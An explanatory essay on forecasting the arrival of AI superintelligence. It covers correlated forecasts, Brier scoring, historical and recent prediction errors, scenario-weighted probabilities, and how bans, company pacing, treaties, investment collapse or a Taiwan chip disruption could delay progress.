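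Random invitations don't fully solve this, because people can decline. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and about 14% answered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI researchers, read the questions and declined because he thought they promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. The organisers found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but that doesn't show whether people who shared Dietterich's opinions were less likely to answer.

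Forecasts from AI companies also call for caution, because saying that superintelligence is near may help a company raise money and hire staff. But company leaders also know about models that outsiders haven't seen, and *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that they were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing it. The employees may be wrong about how close it is, but a request for ways to slow their own industry is hard to dismiss as marketing.

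### Ten forecasters who read the same report

Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence when they have influenced one another or relied on the same source. Suppose ten forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The number of independent forecasters they are worth is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation, so the ten are worth 10 / 5.5, or fewer than two.

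The November forecasts rely on much of the same evidence. Lifland's group, Patel and Mowshowitz were all responding to the same METR assessment, which covered one company. If METR overestimated AI's share of the acceleration, they could all be wrong in the same direction. Within the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave nearly the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed its existing views. Kokotajlo also picked a longer doubling time for uplift partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions.

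It is sensible for an individual to defer to well-informed people, but this can make one person's opinion look like several. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster mentions giving probabilities closer to what he would believe without deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades". It would help if more forecasters did this. Readers can also check what evidence each forecast depends on, and count those that share the same evidence as little more than one.

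## Scoring past forecasts

Forecasters also have track records. Scoring a forecast requires knowing exactly what it predicted, by what date, and with what probability. Many famous predictions about AI leave out at least one of these.

In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026 the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which would make Cowen right. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment isn't neutral, because it owns the trademark "Superforecaster". In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*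 (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites other evidence for parity, including a Metaculus tournament. Silver and Cowen could have prevented the argument by agreeing in advance which people AI had to match.

A forecast can also become impossible to score if its conditions aren't met. The AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI assumes no slowdown in AI development, so nobody will be able to score it if governments impose one.

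### The Brier score

The most common scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens. The first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it hadn't happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. The rule rewards honesty, because someone who believes 60% can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so, but a worse 0.40 by exaggerating to 100%.

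The second forecaster's better score on a single event proves little. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the first forecaster may have been right but unlucky. Twenty independent events of the same kind would be much more informative. If two of them happened, the forecaster who kept saying 10% would have an average score of 0.09, and the one who kept saying 60% would have 0.34. If 12 happened, the averages would be 0.49 and 0.24. But questions about AI are rarely independent. One better training method can raise the scores on ten benchmarks at once, and anyone who failed to expect it will get all ten wrong.

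### Dates that came and went

Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the doubling of coal production, predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The most famous failed forecast in AI is by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders. Simon (1965), in *The shape of automation for men and management*, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates the prediction to 1960 and thinks people exaggerate it. Simon expected humans to keep many jobs, such as face-to-face services, where machines would have less of an advantage. That makes his forecast about employment more sensible, but his claim about what machines could do was wrong whether the deadline was 1980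 or 1985.

I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. This prediction is often quoted, but Minsky vehemently denied making it, and the article had many other errors.

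Less prominent researchers were more careful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The last group could still be right. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years". That range extends to 2477, so his forecast can't yet be scored as too optimistic.

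### The twenty-year habit

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. Experts' dates often differed by 50 years, and about a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

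They also found that only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which contradicts a joke about the field that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala misread a column in their spreadsheet. They took it to show whether an expert had made each prediction, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority, so Good and Ray Kurzweil were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong redid the analysis, 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

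The database may also contain too many early dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that predictions of early arrival are more likely to be published. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in a related collection came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and one blogger's interviews.

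A habit of saying "20 years" suggests that people aren't responding much to evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular prediction is wrong. Someone who said 16 to 25 years in 2012 was predicting 2028 to 2037, which looks quite reasonable now.

### Eighteen months of underestimates

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

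| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
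| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were bad, though better than most people's. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86 now that AI has solved one. He did well on the time horizon, predicting six hours by the end of 2026. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high.

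He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as tiny, although it can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, similarly warned in 1963 that people tend to extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially, so their predictions are often far too conservative.

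### Superforecasters and AI

Superforecasters have done badly on AI since before ChatGPT. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together for a tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they had given to what AI went on to achieve:

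| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84. A coin would have scored 0.25.

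These people were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to get much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple program that extended the current trend.

AI is still hard to forecast. Alexander calls it a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail on it. This summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems this year.

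### How the choice of measures matters

Todd's comparison is useful, but several of his choices could favour people who expect fast progress. Most of his measures were rising quickly, and a record score on a benchmark can't fall. When the best score is 2%, a forecaster has far more room to guess too low than too high. Most of the measures also come from mathematics and programming, which are unusually easy to train AI on. Todd mentions that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, but he gives this much less attention than the benchmarks. Because all the results come from the same 18 months, one unexpectedly fast period may account for most of the errors.

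*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, grades the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September it had settled five and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is very small, and prominent predictions are probably bolder than average, but three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies, the group Todd found only slightly too optimistic.

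Todd suggests that when company leaders said "six months", readers should have expected six to 18 months. For a product launch, that adds at most a year. But if the same threefold allowance applied to a leader's forecast of superintelligence in four years, the wait could be 12 years.

Forecasters who expected fast progress did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of the 421 people in the 2025 survey whose median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a software test and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test. Even they underestimated revenue, forecasting $16 billion for three leading companies when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

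AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

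### From benchmarks to superintelligence

Recent forecasting errors on benchmarks and revenue were mostly underestimates, while many of the early dates for human-level AI were decades too soon. These records are consistent because people can expect a machine to pass a test later than it does and still overestimate what passing it will mean. Many early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would capture the core of human intelligence. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took 40 years, and the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess.

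A forecaster predicting a benchmark score a year ahead can start from the current score and extend the trend. Superintelligence has no such score, and reaching it may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which takes work and money and is fairly predictable, from "insight", which isn't. Adding chips is mostly grind, but teaching AI to judge a business plan better than any human can may require insight.

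Short-term practice can also teach the wrong habits for long-term forecasting. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasts about the next few months but may be bad advice for the next few decades. Forecasters learn the short-term lesson quickly because they soon see the results, but they may live to check only one or two of their 20-year forecasts.

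The little direct evidence suggests that skill at short-term forecasting doesn't carry over well to long-term questions, or at least doesn't help identify whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on the long-term risks. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it sooner. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise sharply and still think they are a poor measure of how well AI does real work.

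The recent errors justify only a limited change to a predicted date for superintelligence. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and they reached 94% in about a quarter of that time. Dividing a 24-year wait for AGI by four would change 2050 to 2032, but nothing in the record justifies that calculation. Forecasters should move a late date earlier if it depends on slow benchmark progress, but they have less reason to do so if it depends on the difficulty of judging messy work.

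The tournament's next questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Their scores will be 0.98 and 0.83 if he does, and nearly identical, at 0.0001 and 0.0081, if he doesn't.

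## Combining the evidence into probabilities and dates

No single piece of this evidence gives a date for superintelligence, but a forecaster can combine the evidence by describing a few ways the next decades might go. She then estimates the chance of superintelligence by various dates in each scenario and averages the estimates, weighting each scenario by how likely it seems. The result is a probability distribution over dates instead of one predicted year.

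A single year is also a poor basis for planning. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it depends on superintelligence arriving after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case that happens. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that even the median may not help much with decisions.

### Three scenarios

In scenario A, AI-driven research compounds and the gains carry over to every field. In B, progress continues but doesn't compound. In C, progress stalls because compute, data or methods fall short. The table gives the chance of superintelligence by the end of each year if nothing interrupts development. All the scenario figures, weights and halt probabilities in this section are illustrative.

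| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: research compounds | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| B: steady progress | 20% | 75% | 90% |
| C: a stall | 2% | 25% | 60% |

C still reaches 60% because a stall can end when somebody finds a new method.

Suppose one reader gives the scenarios weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. Each multiplies every scenario's figure by its weight and adds the results:

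| Date | Weights of 60/30/10 | Weights of 10/40/50 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 54 + 6 + 0.2 = 60% | 9 + 8 + 1 = 18% |
| By 2040 | 58.2 + 22.5 + 2.5 = 83% | 9.7 + 30 + 12.5 = 52% |
| By 2060 | 59.4 + 27 + 6 = 92% | 9.9 + 36 + 30 = 76% |

The first reader's median date is before the end of 2030 and the second's is around 2039, although the two readers agree about what would happen in each scenario.

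### Where the weights come from

Scenario A requires AI research to accelerate itself and the resulting gains to reach other fields. The first reader gives the first condition a 75% chance and the second an 80% chance if the first holds, which puts the scenario at 60%. The second reader puts the same two probabilities at 25% and 40%, which puts the scenario at 10%.

The chance of compounding depends on whether AI improves faster than ideas get harder to find, whether AI labour or extra chips for experiments caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, and whether AI learns to invent. The chance that the gains carry over depends mainly on whether developers can train AI on work that people struggle to judge.

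The readers then divide their remaining probability between B and C. The first puts a quarter of her 40% on C, the stall, and the second puts a little over half of her 90% on it. A reader has reason to favour C if she doubts that spending on chips can keep growing, that checked answers can replace human text, or that today's methods can form new concepts.

A supplies 54 of the 60 points in the first reader's 2030 figure. If she kept the same weights but thought A gave only a 60% chance by 2030, her total would fall to 42%. The weights matter less for later dates. Moving ten points of weight from C to A adds nearly nine points to the 2030 figure but only four to the 2060 figure.

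### Adding an interruption

If there is a 20% chance of a halt that begins before anyone builds a superintelligence and lasts past 2030, the first reader's figure for 2030 falls from 60% to 48% (0.8 × 60%). Her later figures change much less. If the halt pushes every date back five years, then in that fifth of cases her chance for 2040 is about 72%, the figure she would otherwise have given for 2035. Her overall figure for 2040 drops only from 83% to 81%.

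This calculation assumes that a halt is equally likely in every scenario. But fast progress might frighten governments into acting. If the chance of a halt is 30% in A and 5% in the others, it is still 20% overall, but the 2030 figure falls to 44%. Fast progress also leaves governments less time to act. If the chance is 10% in A and 35% in the others, the 2030 figure is 53%. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar expects the lack of time to matter more.

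### The proposed US ban

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also counts any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is closer to AGI than to ASI, so the ban would have to stop development well before an ASI was possible.

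The pause would last until the agency was set up and the rules were written, while the ban has no end date. But Congress hasn't passed the bill, and the forecasters Oscar cites point out that federal action needs either the President's support or two-thirds of each chamber. They think states are more likely to try but less able to cause long delays.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but it would probably slow them down, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*).

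### Companies that hold back

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. One idea under discussion is to keep future models for internal use only. That wouldn't delay superintelligence much, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. For a substantial delay, companies would have to stop training new models or stop using them for research.

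OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed development a little. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after a series of safety incidents, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

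In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of these measures. The six-week delay would set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days because other research would continue, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the setback. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout an intelligence explosion, a SAR would arrive about two weeks later and TED-AI about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

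Limiting the compute used for research would do more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that the intelligence explosion would be delayed by a year if, starting in January 2027, companies could use no more than 15% of their compute to improve capabilities. In their example of a company without a cap, the share is 64%.

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). The limits would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of what models gain from step-by-step reasoning, so AI could keep improving under such a limit.

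### An international agreement

An agreement would have to restrain at least the United States and China, with enough inspection for each to trust the other. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over "maybe a decade or so". Such an agreement is the deliberate measure most likely to last well past 2030. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown of that length probably needs China's cooperation.

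*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. But Amodei has also said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supports a pause on similar terms. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not limit AI training.

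### A collapse in investment

A collapse in investment would have to stop companies from buying chips, and even then they would keep the ones they own. At DeepMind's growth rates, hardware accounts for about 55% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale:

ln(1.5 × 2.5) / ln(1.5 × 2.5 × 3) ≈ 0.55

If the arrival date depends only on effective compute, each year without any new chips delays superintelligence by about six and a half months. The delay is less than a year because algorithms would keep improving, but researchers would have fewer chips to test them on. If algorithms improved at half their usual pace, each year without new chips would delay superintelligence by about nine months.

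Past AI winters lasted for years, so a three-year collapse is conceivable. By this calculation, it would delay superintelligence by 1.6 to 2.3 years. That could move an arrival in 2029 past 2030, but it would hardly affect the figures for 2060.

### A disruption of chip supply from Taiwan

Fortune (2023) reports that Taiwan's TSMC made roughly 92% of the world's most advanced chips in 2023, and cites an estimate that a blockade of the island would cost the world economy $2 trillion. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive has said the AI industry is short of chips rather than power, so the industry has few chips to spare.

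How long a disruption lasted would depend on whether the factories survived. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a scenario in which Chinese military exercises cut off Taiwan for weeks or months. Six months without new chips would delay superintelligence by about three to five months, under the same assumptions as before. A war that destroyed the factories could cut off most of the supply for the years it would take to build replacements.

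This risk depends partly on AI progress. Lawfare argues that China may have more reason to cut off Taiwan's chips if it fears that the United States is about to gain an insurmountable advantage in AI. A forecaster should therefore give a disruption a higher probability in scenario A than in scenario C.

### How much to allow for a slowdown

Oscar reports that a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing will delay TED-AI by a year or more. A one-year delay would only move a date of 2028 to 2029, so this figure can't serve as the 20% chance of a halt in the earlier calculation. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year one ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about China.

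The chance of a deliberate halt that lasts past 2030 is therefore probably well below 19%. A chance of 5–10% would raise the first reader's 2030 figure from 48% to 54–57%. A 20% chance makes more sense for someone who expects a treaty or adds a sizeable risk of war over Taiwan.

### Multiplying steps as if they were independent

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying those chances gives less than 2%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* recounts that by March 2016, Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than Silver assumed, so his chances at the last two should have been higher.

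Treating related requirements as independent can also make superintelligence look very unlikely. Suppose it requires better algorithms, money, chips, data and no halt to development, and each has a 60% chance. Multiplying these gives 8%. But if algorithms improve, investors will pay for more chips, and AI can help produce data. If the chances are instead 60%, 80%, 85%, 90% and 90%, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded, the result is 33%. Developers may also find a way around one of the steps, which would raise the probability further.

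Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps works if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, as in the weights for scenario A. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far in recommending that people avoid this style of reasoning altogether.

Treating routes to superintelligence as independent when they share an obstacle makes success look too likely. Five independent routes with a 30% chance each would give an 83% chance that at least one succeeds. If all five depend on solving the same problem, the true chance could be close to 30%.

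### Leaving out unknown obstacles

A list of obstacles includes only the ones somebody has thought of. One remedy is to reserve some weight for a fourth scenario, "something else", with a wide spread of dates. If this scenario gets 10% of the weight and has a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2030, the first reader's figure falls from 60% to 57% and the second's rises from 18% to 19%. The second figure can rise because surprises can also speed things up, as Anthropic's acceleration did for the AI Futures Project's August model.

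### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the second reader chose her weights before METR's report on Anthropic, and thinks its findings are three times as likely in scenario A as in B or C. Her weight on A should rise from 10% to 25%:

(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9) = 0.25

Her chance for 2030 then rises from 18% to 30%. Next she reads that Lifland's group and Patel have moved their dates earlier. Both were largely reacting to METR's report, which she has already counted. If she treated their changes as new evidence of the same strength, she would be counting the report twice, and her weight on A and her chance for 2030 would both reach 50%. She would also be counting it twice if she used it to raise her weight on A and then again to raise A's figure for 2030.

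### Mixing forecasts with and without a slowdown

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues leaves out the possibility of a slowdown, so Oscar added one using the Swift Centre's figures. He assumed that a slowdown is equally likely however soon TED-AI would otherwise arrive. This made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

Other forecasts already allow for a slowdown, so a reader who lowers them for that risk counts it twice. For example, if a forecaster considers bans and wars and gives a 48% chance of superintelligence by 2030, cutting that by a fifth for a possible halt would wrongly lower it to 38%.
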